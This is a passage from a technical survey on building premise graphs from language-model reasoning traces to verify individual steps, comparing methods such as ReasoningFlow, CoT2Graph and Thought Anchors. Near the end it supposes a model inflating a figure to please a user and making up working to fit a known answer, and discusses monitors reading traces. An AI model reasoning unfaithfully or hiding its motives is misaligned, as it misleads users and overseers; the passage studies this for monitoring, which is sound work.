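Datasets with premise links for other subjects existed before PARC, including the entailment trees of Dalvi and colleagues. *STREET* (2023) also covers school science questions, along with 500 logic puzzles from law-school admission tests and 1,030 GSM8K problems. Its definition requires a step's premises to contain enough information to support the step, but doesn't require each premise to be necessary.

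Newer models can recover links very accurately when the steps are clear. *Diagnostic Analysis* uses 2,417 questions that require several lookups in a row, such as finding an author's birthplace and then that town's mayor. The models received the sub-questions, their answers and the source paragraphs, and only had to add the links. On a score combining precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, Llama 3.1 8B got 0.80, Llama 3.1 70B got 0.90, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both got 0.99.

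Part of this success comes from the questions, since more than half need only two lookups, which leaves little room for a wrong link. Llama 3.1 70B's most common mistake, in 19% of cases, was to replace an intermediate link with a shortcut, usually straight to the final answer. This does more harm than adding an indirect ancestor, because the true link disappears. When the models also had to write the steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 89% of the reference links and Llama 3.1 8B only 34%.

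Solutions to science problems may need more than one kind of link between steps. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) returns to pairwise queries, in which a model sees the problem and two steps and classifies the relation between them, with labels such as inference or repetition of the same idea. The model therefore doesn't have to call every related pair a premise and its conclusion, as it did in the yes-or-no version.

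Other studies fix in advance which links can exist. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), GPT-5 turns explanations of why a scientific claim is wrong into graphs that always run from the claim, through the study's context and findings, to the fallacy. Human annotators largely agreed with the graphs, but the fixed order determines much of the linking before the model reads an explanation.

Such a scheme can also exclude real premises. *Capturing Legal Reasoning Paths from Facts to Law in Court Judgments* (2025) uses a GPT model to link facts, legal norms and their application, with two legal experts checking the results. Its scheme has no link from one norm to another, so it can't represent a judgment that uses one norm to support another.

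Two models can produce quite different graphs from the same reasoning. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to turn 750 diagnostic traces into graphs with an average of 47 statements and 59 links. The author, a physician, reviewed 30 of them, judged 98.4% of the links correct, and found that the graphs captured 94.8% of the explicit, clinically important relationships. But when Claude Opus 4.7 built graphs for 20 of the traces, their average similarity to GPT-5.4's was only 0.593. A reviewer who checks whether each link is acceptable could approve two quite different graphs, so high precision in such a review doesn't mean that the model found the one correct set of premises.

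Sometimes the premise isn't in the text. A medical or legal argument can rely on facts that any reader would supply, though mathematical solutions do this less often. When the earlier statements neither imply nor contradict a step, *VeriCoT* (2025) has a model propose the missing premises, either from the source documents or from common sense (for example, that a father is a parent). It keeps only proposals consistent with what the trace has already established. A consistent proposal can still be false, so someone also has to check whether the added premises are true.

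## Turning a long reasoning trace into a graph

Every step in the shop's accounts states a result, so the links from each step to its premises describe most of what the solution does. In a long trace, a reasoning model also writes out plans, repeats parts of the question, makes assumptions to see where they lead, doubts and checks its own results, and drops one approach for another. A sentence like "let me double-check" has no premise set because it makes no claim.

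A checker that treats such sentences as claims will raise false alarms. Process reward models are trained to score each step of a solution. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that between 24% and 51% of the steps these models flagged as errors in long traces were plans or comments. Such steps are common, and the study's traces contain an average of about 19 checks partway through a solution and 6 checks of a finished answer.

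Assumptions cause a different problem. If a model supposes that a number is even to show that it cannot be, the steps that follow may be false without being mistakes, and a plain premise graph does not mark such steps. In 1,260 traces, Lee and colleagues counted 161 proofs by contradiction and 2,514 places where the model tried possible cases one at a time.

Building a graph that records all this takes four stages: cutting the trace into steps, labelling the steps, finding the earlier steps that each one links to, and labelling the links. ReasoningFlow uses all four. *REASONINGFLOW* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) tried an earlier version on 30 traces. Other methods combine or skip some stages.

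### Cutting the trace into steps

Reasoning models leave blank lines between paragraphs, so the simplest way to split a trace into steps is to cut there. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, start this way, but a hard problem produces too many fragments to compare, so they have DeepSeek-V3 group neighbouring fragments into larger steps. Because the model groups them differently each time, the researchers generate several groupings and keep the one that scores best on having similar text within steps, different text in neighbouring steps and a reasonable step length. Their traces average about 9 to 19 steps.

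Other methods cut the trace at words that signal a change of direction. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, cut at phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, choose their cutting words by counting which ones most often open a paragraph in a large collection of traces. CoT2Graph, the method in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, cuts at words such as "Therefore" and "However" and merges any fragment shorter than 100 characters. On one model's answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, these cuts agreed with GPT-5 Mini's 91.5% of the time. Rules like these take little compute and give the same result every time.

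The drawback of large steps is that one step can serve several purposes. Lee and colleagues give the example "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", which states a result and then plans a check. Only the result can be wrong. ReasoningFlow treats each sentence as a step and splits a sentence when its clauses serve different purposes. This makes it clearer what a verifier should judge but produces many more steps.

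A clause's role is hard to identify by rule, so this finer cutting needs a language model. Models that had to cut a whole trace at once sometimes changed its wording or left pieces of more than 10,000 characters. Lee and colleagues therefore cut at paragraph ends by rule, have a Gemini model divide the paragraphs, and use a program to match the pieces to the original text. In 95.6% of the places where the model's cuts differed from a person's, one had divided a sentence further than the other, and the model made the extra cut in about two thirds of these cases. From examples, the researchers judged that such differences have little effect on the overall graph.

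### Labelling the steps

ReasoningFlow has eight labels for the steps a model writes, and a ninth, Context, for the question and any other text the user supplies.

| Label | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Derives something from earlier steps | "So, there are no real solutions to the inequality." |
| Planning | Introduces what comes next | "Let me calculate the numerator:" |
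| Reflection | Comments on earlier steps | "This is confusing." |
| Fact | Recalls outside knowledge | "2^10 is 1024." |
| Restatement | Repeats the question or an earlier step | "As before, this is approximately 13.928" |
| Assumption | Supposes something that may be false | "If it were 4, ..." |
| Example | Gives an instance of a general idea | "Take n = 1:" |
| Conclusion | Offers an answer to the question | "Final answer is 5." |

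A verifier has to check a Fact differently from a Reasoning step. A Fact must not use anything from the question or the earlier steps, so the verifier has to judge it from outside knowledge. Steps that rely on common knowledge and have no premise to cite can be labelled this way. With the Assumption label, a verifier can see which steps hold only if an assumption does.

A Gemini model labels all the steps of a trace in one call, and a second call picks out the conclusions. Lee and colleagues added the second call because the model sometimes marked no conclusion, although every trace must have at least one.

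### Finding and labelling the links

ReasoningFlow queries a model once per step, as Mukherjee and colleagues did for short solutions. The model lists the smallest complete set of earlier steps that the current step needs and labels each link. The current step's label limits which labels its links can have. For example, only a Reflection can receive a link that marks approval.

The 2025 version set two rules for drawing links. First, the linked steps must include whatever the current step's pronouns and symbols refer to, so that a reader could understand and judge the current step from those steps alone. Second, if the trace repeats a statement, the link goes to the copy that the current passage refers to, or to the earliest copy if the passage doesn't refer to one.

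The 2026 version has 14 link labels.

| Label | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| infer | Premise to result | "r²h = 2r³" → "h = 2r" |
| execute | Plan to the step that carries it out | "Let me consider some examples" → the first example |
| restate | Statement to its repetition | A figure in the question → the same figure in the trace |
| elaborate-fact | General fact to a more specific one | Recalling that an equation exists → writing it out |
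| exemplify | Idea to an instance of it | "the valid range is 0 < c < 9" → "Take c = 4" |
| proceed | Reason for a plan to the plan | Finding no pattern → deciding to assume there is none |
| verify | Step to a plan to check it | "So, a + b = 7/2" → "But let me double-check" |
| decompose | Broad plan to part of it | Planning a calculation → its first multiplication |
| backtrack | Plan to an alternative plan | One approach → "Alternatively, ..." |
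| positive | Step to approval of it | An answer → "I think that's it" |
| negative | Step to rejection of it | A count of atoms → "Wait, no" |
| uncertain | Step to doubt about it | "Is this formula correct?" → "I'm not entirely sure" |
| support | Result to the same result, reached separately | A first answer → a matching second one |
| attack | Step to one that contradicts or corrects it | "The answer is Wednesday" → "The final answer is Tuesday" |

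Only "infer" corresponds closely to a premise link. It was the most common label in both versions, and its predecessor, "premise–conclusion", made up 41% of the links in the 2025 traces.

Other methods find links in ways that suit fewer, larger steps. Xiong and colleagues ask DeepSeek-V3 to label every pair of steps in a single call: the earlier step supports the later one, contradicts it or is independent of it. They repeat the call until the proportions of the three labels stabilise, and keep a link only if it appears in enough of the answers. CoT2Graph asks about one pair at a time, and the model also rates the strength of each link from 0 to 10. This requires many calls for long traces, since a trace of 456 steps has about 104,000 pairs.

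Zhang and colleagues limit the candidates to the steps on the current line of reasoning and the ends of a few other branches. This keeps the prompt short, but the model can't choose a premise from the middle of an abandoned branch. Reasoning models may well return to results from there, so a verifier that relied on these links could miss a premise it needs.

### A short passage as a graph

Suppose a reasoning model works on the shop's accounts and has found that the boxes bring $96 (#6). It continues:

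"The crates bring 5 × $30 = $180. So takings are $96 + $180 = $276. I'm not sure about that. Wait, let me check the crates. 5 × $30 is $150, not $180. So takings are $246."

ReasoningFlow's rules would give a graph like this, with #2 as the given statement about the crates:

| Step | Text | Label | Incoming links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The crates bring $180 | Reasoning | infer from #2 |
| B | Takings are $276 | Reasoning | infer from #6 and A |
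| C | I'm not sure about that | Reflection | uncertain from B |
| D | Wait, let me check the crates | Planning | verify from A, proceed from C |
| E | 5 × $30 is $150, not $180 | Reasoning | infer from #2, execute from D, attack from A |
| F | So takings are $246 | Reasoning | infer from #6 and E, attack from B |

Six of the twelve links are premise links. A graph with only those six would contain two figures for the crates and two for the takings, but it wouldn't record that the model had replaced the first of each. It would also leave C and D unconnected. With the labels, a program can send A, B, E and F to a verifier and skip C and D.

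The program should also use the labels to choose the verifier's context. To judge F, a verifier needs only the $96 and the $150. If the program also included B because of the "attack" link, the rejected total of $276 might mislead the verifier. Lee and colleagues intend a step's linked predecessors to be the smallest set that is enough to judge it. In a case like this, only the "infer" links meet that standard.

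The labels also let users search for kinds of behaviour. The 2025 version came with a query tool that finds a check by looking for three steps: a statement, a plan to verify it, and a later step that follows from the plan and supports or refutes the statement. In the passage above, these are A, D and E.

### Human agreement and the size of the graphs

Four of the 2026 study's authors annotated 31 traces by hand to test whether people could apply the labels consistently, with two working independently on each trace. The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, and covered maths, physics and chemistry. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.89 for the step labels and 0.92 for the links and their labels.

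These scores are high. Most of the 122,630 possible links don't exist, but alpha corrects for chance, so annotators couldn't have reached 0.92 just by leaving most pairs unlinked. However, the annotators had designed the labels themselves, so people who knew only the written guide might agree less. They also worked from the same cuts, which one of them had made, so the scores don't measure whether people would cut a trace in the same places.

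The most common disagreements were about whether a step was Reasoning or something else. One annotator labelled "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X" Reasoning, and another labelled it Planning. The step's label also affects the type of its outgoing links, which would be "infer" from a Reasoning step and "execute" from a Planning step. It would also determine whether a verifier judged the step.

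Lee and colleagues then had Gemini models annotate 1,260 traces containing 247,700 steps in total, though the models' links agreed with human annotators' links less than the annotators' links agreed with each other. The traces came from three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B) and two ordinary models, which worked on 30 AIME problems, 198 GPQA questions and 24 debatable statements to argue for or against.

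The number of steps varied greatly. QwQ averaged 456 on the AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model, averaged 29 on the debating task. But the average number of incoming links per step stayed between 1.3 and 2.0 for every model and task. Steps in long traces therefore seem to draw on about as few earlier statements as steps in Mukherjee and colleagues' short solutions, which had about one and a half premises per step.

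Checking each step against only its premises could therefore save far more reading on a long trace than on a short solution. For 456 steps, a verifier given the full context would read about 104,000 earlier statements in total, while one given only the linked steps would read at most about 900, even counting links of every kind. For the shop's accounts, the totals were 35 and 10.

Reasoning models also produced graphs with similar structures. Lee and colleagues compared how often each combination of two step labels and a link occurred. On a measure where 0 means identical, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 differed by 0.010, while the corresponding ordinary models differed by 0.083. The graphs varied more by task than by model, so a method for building graphs from one reasoning model's traces may work on another's but might need adjusting for a new subject.

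### Trees, merged steps and reference graphs

Some methods build a tree, in which each step has only one parent. Jiang and colleagues' method, LCoT2Tree, works in five stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3 summarizes the trace as a numbered outline of its main steps.
2. A program cuts the trace into "thoughts" at words such as "Wait".
3. The model matches each thought to one or more steps of the outline.
4. The model decides whether each thought continues the previous one, explores an alternative, backtracks or verifies.
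5. A program places each thought in the tree. If the thought moves further along the outline, it goes below the latest node. If it returns to outline step 2, for example, it starts a new branch from the most recent node at step 1.

For the passage about the crates, suppose the outline has "income from each product" as step 1 and "takings" as step 2. Cutting at "Wait" gives two thoughts, each covering both steps. The tree has two branches from its root, each with two nodes, and the second branch has a verification label. The tree shows that the model went back to check, but its links represent movement through the outline rather than premises. It therefore does not show that $246 depends on both $96 and $150, or that $150 replaced $180.

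*ReJump* (2025) represents the structure of the solution as a tree and separately records the path the model took through it, with a label for each move. Both "verify" and "backtrack" moves return to an earlier node, the first to check it and the second to try a different continuation. This shows more clearly when the model changed course, but the tree still gives each node only one parent.

A tree allows at most one incoming link per node. This is a serious limit for checking, because a step can need two premises, as the takings in the shop's accounts do. Turning ReasoningFlow's graphs into trees would mean discarding at least 23% of the links if steps average 1.3 incoming links each, and at least half if they average 2.0.

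Zhang and colleagues build an acyclic graph, where a step can have several parents, and then merge unbranched runs of steps into single nodes. The smaller graph is easier to summarize but can be less useful for checking, because a verifier that judged a merged node would have to check several inferences at once, as in whole-trace checking.

CoT2Graph merges steps with the same meaning, which affected 10.8% of its nodes. Merging can create loops. If a model states result A, derives B from it and then uses B to confirm A, merging the two statements of A makes A and B depend on each other. The loop records that the model went back over its work, but it prevents a program from going through the graph in order and judging every premise before the steps that use it.

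Another approach starts from known solutions. In *Beyond Input Understanding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied mathematical reasoning in 12 languages. Qwen3.6-Plus wrote five English solutions to each problem, and GPT-5.4 turned them into graphs of the facts and results that each solution needs. GPT-5.4 then looked for those items in a trace and marked each one as established, attempted, wrong or missing. If a solution requires 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, that result counts as attempted if the trace stops at 16 − 3 and wrong if the trace gives 11.

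With this approach, not every remark in a trace needs a place in the graph, and the same graph works for any language. But someone must have solved the problem already, so the approach is better suited to studying how models fail than to checking an answer nobody knows. It could also penalize a trace that reaches the answer by a route absent from all five solutions.

### Predicting the answer from the shape of the graph

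Several of these studies used their graphs to predict whether a trace ends in the right answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses, half of them right, from five reasoning models for each set of questions. They trained a graph neural network, which makes predictions from nodes and links, on four fifths of the responses and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they predicted correctness from trace length alone, which works to some extent because accuracy tends to fall as traces get longer.

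Averaged over the sets of questions, predictions from length alone were right for 67% to 72% of responses, depending on the model, and predictions from the trees for 71% to 77%. The improvement was largest, 7 to 15 points, on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. On programming problems it was less than 2 points for every model. Each test had only about 400 responses, so differences that small could be due to chance.

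CoT2Graph did slightly better than the trees on GPQA:

| Model that wrote the traces | Length alone | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The predictor used the links and their labels but none of the text. Simple counts of nodes and links were worse predictors than length, so the improvement probably comes from how the steps connect, not just how many there are.

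Such predictions can help choose between answers. When a model answered each of 600 MMLU-Pro questions five times, its average accuracy was 43.2%. Choosing the answer CoT2Graph rated most likely to be right raised accuracy to 54.5%, while choosing with a reward model that read the text raised it to 50.8%. Always choosing a right answer when at least one of the five was right would have given 68.3%.

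Zhang and colleagues also improved answer selection by up to 19.3% with a reward model trained on comparisons between traces. The comparisons drew on the content of the steps as well as the graph, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the graph's shape. They trained the model only on traces with correct answers, so that it would learn to prefer better reasoning rather than just recognize correct answers.

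Xiong and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.68 between accuracy and each of three features of a graph: how densely its steps connect, how many steps lead to more than one later step, and how many draw on more than one earlier step. The correlation for density can be reproduced from just nine averages, one for each combination of three models and three kinds of prompt. It therefore shows that the models and prompts with higher accuracy tended to have denser graphs, but not that a denser trace is more likely to be right than another trace from the same model.

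This difference may explain why the findings seem to conflict. Jiang and colleagues link wrong answers to too much branching, and CoT2Graph links them to steps that combine many earlier ones, but Xiong and colleagues find more of both where accuracy is higher. A stronger model could produce more complex graphs in general, even if its most complex ones come from the traces that fail. The studies also define branching differently. Xiong and colleagues count a takings figure that supports both the tax and the remainder as a branch, whereas in LCoT2Tree a branch means that the model returned to an earlier part of the outline.

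None of these predictions identifies which step is wrong. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* tested whether the graph can do this by training a network to classify individual steps without their text. It recognized 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of steps containing an error, such as a miscalculation or an unsupported claim. Redundancy depends on how a step relates to the others, so it affects the graph, but a native error often doesn't. If #7 in the shop's accounts gave $150 instead of $180, the graph would have the same ten nodes and ten arrows, and a verifier would still have to read #2 and #7 to find out which figure was right.

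## Testing whether the links are right

A premise link can be right in three senses: a careful reader would draw the same link, the linked premises are enough to tell whether the step is correct, or the model used those premises when it wrote the step. The citation in the rainfall problem is wrong in the first two senses because it left out the March figure, which the step needed. It is probably wrong in the third sense too, because the model presumably used that figure anyway.

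Links can also pass two of the tests and fail the third. Suppose someone told a model the shop's answer in advance and the model made up working to fit. A reader might agree with every link, and every step might follow from its premises, even though the model didn't use those steps to reach the answer.

### Agreement with a careful reader

Lee and colleagues, who built ReasoningFlow, compared several models' links with links marked by people in 31 long traces. A model's link counted as correct only if it joined the same two steps as a human link and had the same label. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 0.646 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). GPT-5.1 scored 0.574 and GPT-5 mini 0.425. If Gemini's precision and recall were about equal, roughly a third of its links matched no human link, and it missed roughly a third of the human links.

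Some of these mistakes wouldn't affect a checker. If a model joins the right two steps but labels the link "execute" instead of "infer", this counts as one wrong link and one missing link, but a program that ignored the labels would still give the verifier the right text. In other ways the test was easier than real use, because a person had already divided the traces into steps and the examples in the models' prompts drew on the annotators' discussions of their disagreements. In the full dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed repeatedly on 289 of the 1,260 traces, so Gemini 3 Flash, which had scored 0.583, annotated those.

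Ambiguity in the task doesn't seem to explain the low score, because two people agreed on links and labels much more closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92) than Gemini 3.1 Pro and a person did (0.68).

Lee and colleagues also report a much higher F1 score of 0.869. For this test, one annotator corrected the model's labels and links in 30 traces, and the score compares the originals with the corrected versions. Editing can inflate agreement because every link the editor leaves alone counts as a match. The editor has to notice that a link is wrong to remove it, or that one is missing to add it, which is harder in a long trace. Sometimes more than one link is also acceptable. If a trace states a result twice, a person starting from scratch might link to the copy the model didn't choose, but an editor has little reason to change the model's link.

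Lee and colleagues expect that annotators working from scratch would agree less. The two tests also used different traces, so editing may not explain the whole gap. The higher score is stronger evidence that readers would accept most of the links than that they would have drawn the same links themselves. The same caution applies to PERL, whose authors reviewed o1-preview's labels instead of writing their own.

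### How missed links add up

Many uses of the graph need several links at once, so even a recall of 90% can be too low. If a model finds each link with probability $r$, and its misses are independent, it finds all $k$ links with probability $r^k$.

| Links needed | 90% recall | 97% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% |
| 2 | 81% | 94% |
| 4 | 66% | 89% |
| 6 | 53% | 83% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% |

A step with two premises therefore has both of them 81% of the time, and a path of ten links is complete 35% of the time. The longest path in Mukherjee and colleagues' short solutions averaged about six links, and paths in long traces can be much longer.

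Misses probably aren't independent, since a confusing step may cause several misses at once. At 90% recall, the chance of finding both of two premises could be from 80% to 90%, so assuming independence makes little difference. The chance of finding all ten links in a path could be from 0% to 90%, so the 35% is only a rough guide.

A graph can also have more than one route between two steps. In the shop's accounts, the error in #7 carries into the takings (#8), which affect the answer in #10 both directly and through the tax (#9). With 90% recall and independent misses, at least one full route from #7 to #10 survives 88% of the time. Most of the other 12% comes from missing the link between #7 and #8, which both routes share.

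Lee and colleagues checked their own graphs for missing links. They read 30 steps that contained errors but seemed to have no effect on any answer. In 10% of cases, a missing link explained why the step seemed to have no effect.

Suppose the shop's graph is missing only the link from #7 to #8. A premises-only verifier then has to judge "Takings are $276" from only the $96 from the boxes. The result depends on how it treats the other $180, which has no source in the premises it was given.

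| Step | True status | Verifier rejects #8 | Verifier accepts #8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| #7 Crates bring $180 | native error | native error | native error |
| #8 Takings are $276 | accumulation error | native error | correct |
| #9 Tax is $55.20 | accumulation error | accumulation error | correct |
| #10 $180.80 is left | accumulation error | accumulation error | correct |

If the verifier rejects #8, the checker reports two native errors, and someone may waste time looking for a mistake in a correct addition. If the verifier accepts #8, which is more likely when the step spells out "$96 + $180 = $276", the program finds no wrong premise linked to it. The checker then reports the mistake in #7 but marks the wrong answer as correct.

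The missing link would not affect a checker that only reports whether the solution contains an error, because #7 fails either way. But if the solution were right, with $150 in #7 and $246 in #8, a strict verifier given only #6 would reject a sound step, and therefore the whole solution.

Mukherjee and colleagues reduce this risk by always giving the verifier the full question. In the correct solution, the verifier could work out from #2 that the crates bring $150 and accept the takings. This may be one reason imperfect links did little harm in their tests. They had three large models classify steps from four sets of problems, using either the models' own links or the reference links. Accuracy differed by at most 3.5 percentage points, and in four of the twelve comparisons it was slightly higher with the models' own links. Having the question helps less in a long trace, because the missing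 premise may be the result of many earlier steps that the verifier can't easily redo from the question.

### Whether the cited premises are enough

Agreement with human links is a good test only if people cite enough to support each step. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) examines this using P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems with human-written derivations. For each step, the writer cites the premises or earlier steps that support it.

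The dataset already gives the problems' premises in first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for words such as "all", "some" and "not". It doesn't give the steps in this form, so Ansari and Liza had OpenAI's o3-mini translate them, with instructions to preserve any mistakes. A logic solver called Z3 then tested whether the cited premises $S_i$ entail the step $c_i$, meaning that the step must be true if they are. The solver adds the opposite of the step to the premises and looks for a contradiction:

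$$S_i \models c_i \quad\text{exactly when}\quad S_i \cup \{\neg c_i\} \text{ has no solution.}$$

If a step failed, Ansari and Liza repeated the test with all the problem's premises. If it failed again, they read it to find out why.

| Result | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the cited premises | 1,075 | 82.4% |
| Follows only when all the problem's premises are available | 191 | 14.6% |
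| Fails because of a human reasoning error | 21 | 1.6% |
| Fails because o3-mini mistranslated the step | 11 | 0.8% |
| Fails because the dataset's own formulas are wrong | 7 | 0.5% |

About 97% of the 1,305 steps followed from something in the problem, so the writers were much better at drawing conclusions than at citing every premise they relied on. In one problem, the first premise is that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and the second is that he belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The writer concluded that some German politician belonged to both, but cited only the second premise. A reader who has just seen the first premise would hardly notice the gap, but a verifier given only the second would be missing the fact that Schmidt was a German politician.

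Translation errors explain few of the 230 initial failures. The 11 confirmed cases are less than 5%, though there could be more among the 191 steps that passed the second test. If o3-mini translated a step into a stronger claim, that claim might not follow from the cited premises but might still follow from the whole problem. Ansari and Liza did not manually check these 191 steps, but they read 50 translations of steps that had passed the first test and found 46 faithful, three too strong and one with a changed meaning. If 6% of the 191 were also too strong, that would add about 11 cases, bringing translation errors to roughly a tenth of the failures. The rate could be higher among steps that failed the first test, but it would have to be many times higher to explain most of the failures.

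The 82.4% also excludes flawed parts of the dataset. Ansari and Liza kept 386 of the 871 problems that had derivations. They dropped most of the others because the dataset's formulas for them were unusable or did not support the stated answer. In the 386 problems they kept, 143 steps had no usable translation, and 48 cited an earlier step missing from the published derivation. Counting those 48 as failures would lower the figure to 79%.

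This test is stricter than the definition of a premise set because a wrong step fails even if its citations are exactly right, as #7 would with its citation of #2. One of the P-FOLIO writers made a mistake of this kind. According to the premise, the song "As It Was" was not *both* classical music that Max listens to *and* from the 12th century, and the writer concluded that it was neither. The premise was enough to show that this conclusion doesn't follow. The test is also looser than the definition, because a language model might have accepted the conclusion anyway, given that the song really isn't from the 12th century.

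On the other hand, extra premises never make a step fail, so the test provides no evidence that the citations are minimal.

Human citations are therefore an imperfect standard for judging a model's links. A model that cited both premises about Schmidt would score lower on precision when compared with the human citations, even though its links would be better.

### Whether the model used the premises

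A link that passes both tests may still not reflect how the model produced the step. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this using attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text. They blocked all attention to one sentence in a finished trace and measured how much the model's predictions changed for each later sentence.

Let $p_t$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the possible tokens (words or parts of words) at position $t$, and let $p_t^{-i}$ be its probabilities when sentence $s_i$ is hidden. The effect of $s_i$ on a later sentence $s_j$ is

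$$D(i \to j) = \frac{1}{|s_j|} \sum_{t \in s_j} \log d\!\left(p_t,\, p_t^{-i}\right),$$

where $|s_j|$ is the number of tokens in $s_j$, and $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. In the shop's accounts, hiding #7 should make "$276" less likely in #8 if the model added the $180 to get it.

The experiments used 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, averaging 144 sentences, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten competition maths problems. Blocking attention puts the model in conditions it wasn't trained on, which could itself change the predictions, so Bogdan and colleagues compared the results with those of a second method. They had the model continue the trace 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it, which let it write a different sentence there. They then compared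 how often a given later sentence appeared after the original sentence and after a replacement with a different meaning.

The two methods agreed only modestly. Their average rank correlation was 0.20 (1 would mean the same ordering of sentence pairs, and 0 no relation), rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because the second method also counts effects that pass through other sentences and depends on random samples. But a high score from blocking attention is, by itself, weak evidence that one sentence depends on another.

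The second method also showed that the sentences with the most influence on the answer often aren't premises. Sentences that made plans, expressed doubt or backtracked had more influence than calculations. In one problem, the model had to find the number of binary digits in the base-16 number 66666. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the first digit needs only three. It then decided to convert the number to decimal, and its continuations from that sentence on were much more likely to reach the right answer, 19. A checker would skip that decision because it doesn't state a result.

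Lee and colleagues tested whether causal scores match the links in the text. They applied the attention-blocking method to QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on maths and science questions and used the scores to predict ReasoningFlow's links. For both models and both sets of questions, the scores did better than random guesses, but not significantly better than linking each step to the few steps just before it.

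Errors in the text links explain some of the mismatch. Lee and colleagues examined 30 of the pairs that had the highest causal scores but no link in the graph. In 23.3% of them, the annotation had wrongly left out a link. The other pairs were unrelated in the text or connected only through other steps.

### Why textual and causal links differ

The mismatch may arise because the model doesn't reach its steps in the way the text suggests. It could already have a result before writing the derivation, or copy the form of a nearby calculation. But the scores could be the same even if the model used every premise it appears to use.

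The causal score averages over all the tokens in a step. In "So takings are $276", only the number depends on the crates. The other words depend mostly on the style and subject of the surrounding sentences, so nearby sentences can get high scores without being premises. Repetition can also hide a real dependence. If a trace gives the crates' total twice and the experimenter hides one copy, the model can still use the other, so the score may barely change. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't fully handle steps with several sufficient causes.

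The comparison with nearby steps is also demanding, because many real premises are close to the steps that use them. A method could detect real dependence and still do no better than distance alone. Comparing linked and unlinked pairs the same distance apart would show whether the causal scores add information beyond distance. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment on artificial logic problems in which a classifier recovered premise links from a model's internal states. This suggests models can represent these links even if blocking attention doesn't reveal them.

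More targeted interventions could give clearer evidence. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026) describes a test that needs no access to the model's internals. The experimenter changes the meaning of a premise, has the model solve the problem again and compares each step's conclusion with the original. As a control, the experimenter rewords the premise without changing its meaning. In the shop's accounts, raising the crate price in #2 to $40 should change #7, but rewording #2 as "Each of the 5 crates sold for $30" should not. A step that changes in both cases may just be sensitive to wording. But the new price would also change #8, #9 and #10, so the test detects indirect as well as direct dependence.

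*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses interventions that should produce a specific new answer. In the shop example, this would mean replacing the $180 with $150 and checking whether the final answer becomes $156.80. That result would be much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, which any disturbance might cause.

### Validity and motives

The mismatch matters little for checking validity, since a step can follow from its premises however the model reached it. The verifier needs links complete enough to determine whether each step follows, and a reader or a logic solver can test that completeness without examining the model.

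Causal dependence matters more when someone wants to predict the effect of a correction. According to the text links, changing #7 to $150 should change the answer. But if the answer of $180.80 was fixed from the start, the model might keep it and adjust the working to fit. Only an intervention on the model could show whether this happens.

This matters most for people who monitor a trace to find out why a model acted as it did. Suppose the shop's owner had told the model that he hoped to have about $180 left, and the model had inflated the crates' total to please him. A premises-only check would catch the wrong multiplication but report it the same way as an accidental error. The owner's remark caused the error, but it wouldn't appear among the premises of #7 because it gives no reason to believe that the crates bring $180. A monitor would need to read the whole conversation, including the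 plans and comments that a validity checker leaves out. Even then, the model might not have written down its motive.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* proposes measuring the gap between the two kinds of dependence directly, by comparing how much each step helps predict later steps against how much it supports them in the text. Developers could also use this measure as a training target, to make a model rely on the steps its reasoning appears to rely on. A premise graph from such a model would be more useful to a monitor, but this training could also teach the model to make its text and predictions agree without revealing everything that influenced them.

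## Checking each step against its premises with a language model

Once the steps of a solution are linked to their premises, a program can use the links to choose what a verifier reads with each step. Mukherjee and colleagues do this with the links that PARC recovers. They also use the links to find steps that inherit an earlier mistake, without calling a model again.

### PARC's checks on the shop's accounts

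A language model checks each step in two calls. In the arithmetic call, it is given only the step and checks it for miscalculations. In the logic call, it is given the step, the full question and the step's premises, and checks whether the step follows from the premises, which it is told to assume are correct. A step that fails either call is a native error. A program then goes through the graph and marks a step as an accumulation error if it passed both calls but has a wrong premise.

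In the shop's accounts, #7 fails the arithmetic call because 5 × 30 is 150. The other four steps pass both calls. The program then marks #8 as an accumulation error because it relies on #7. It marks #9 and #10 the same way because they rely on #8.

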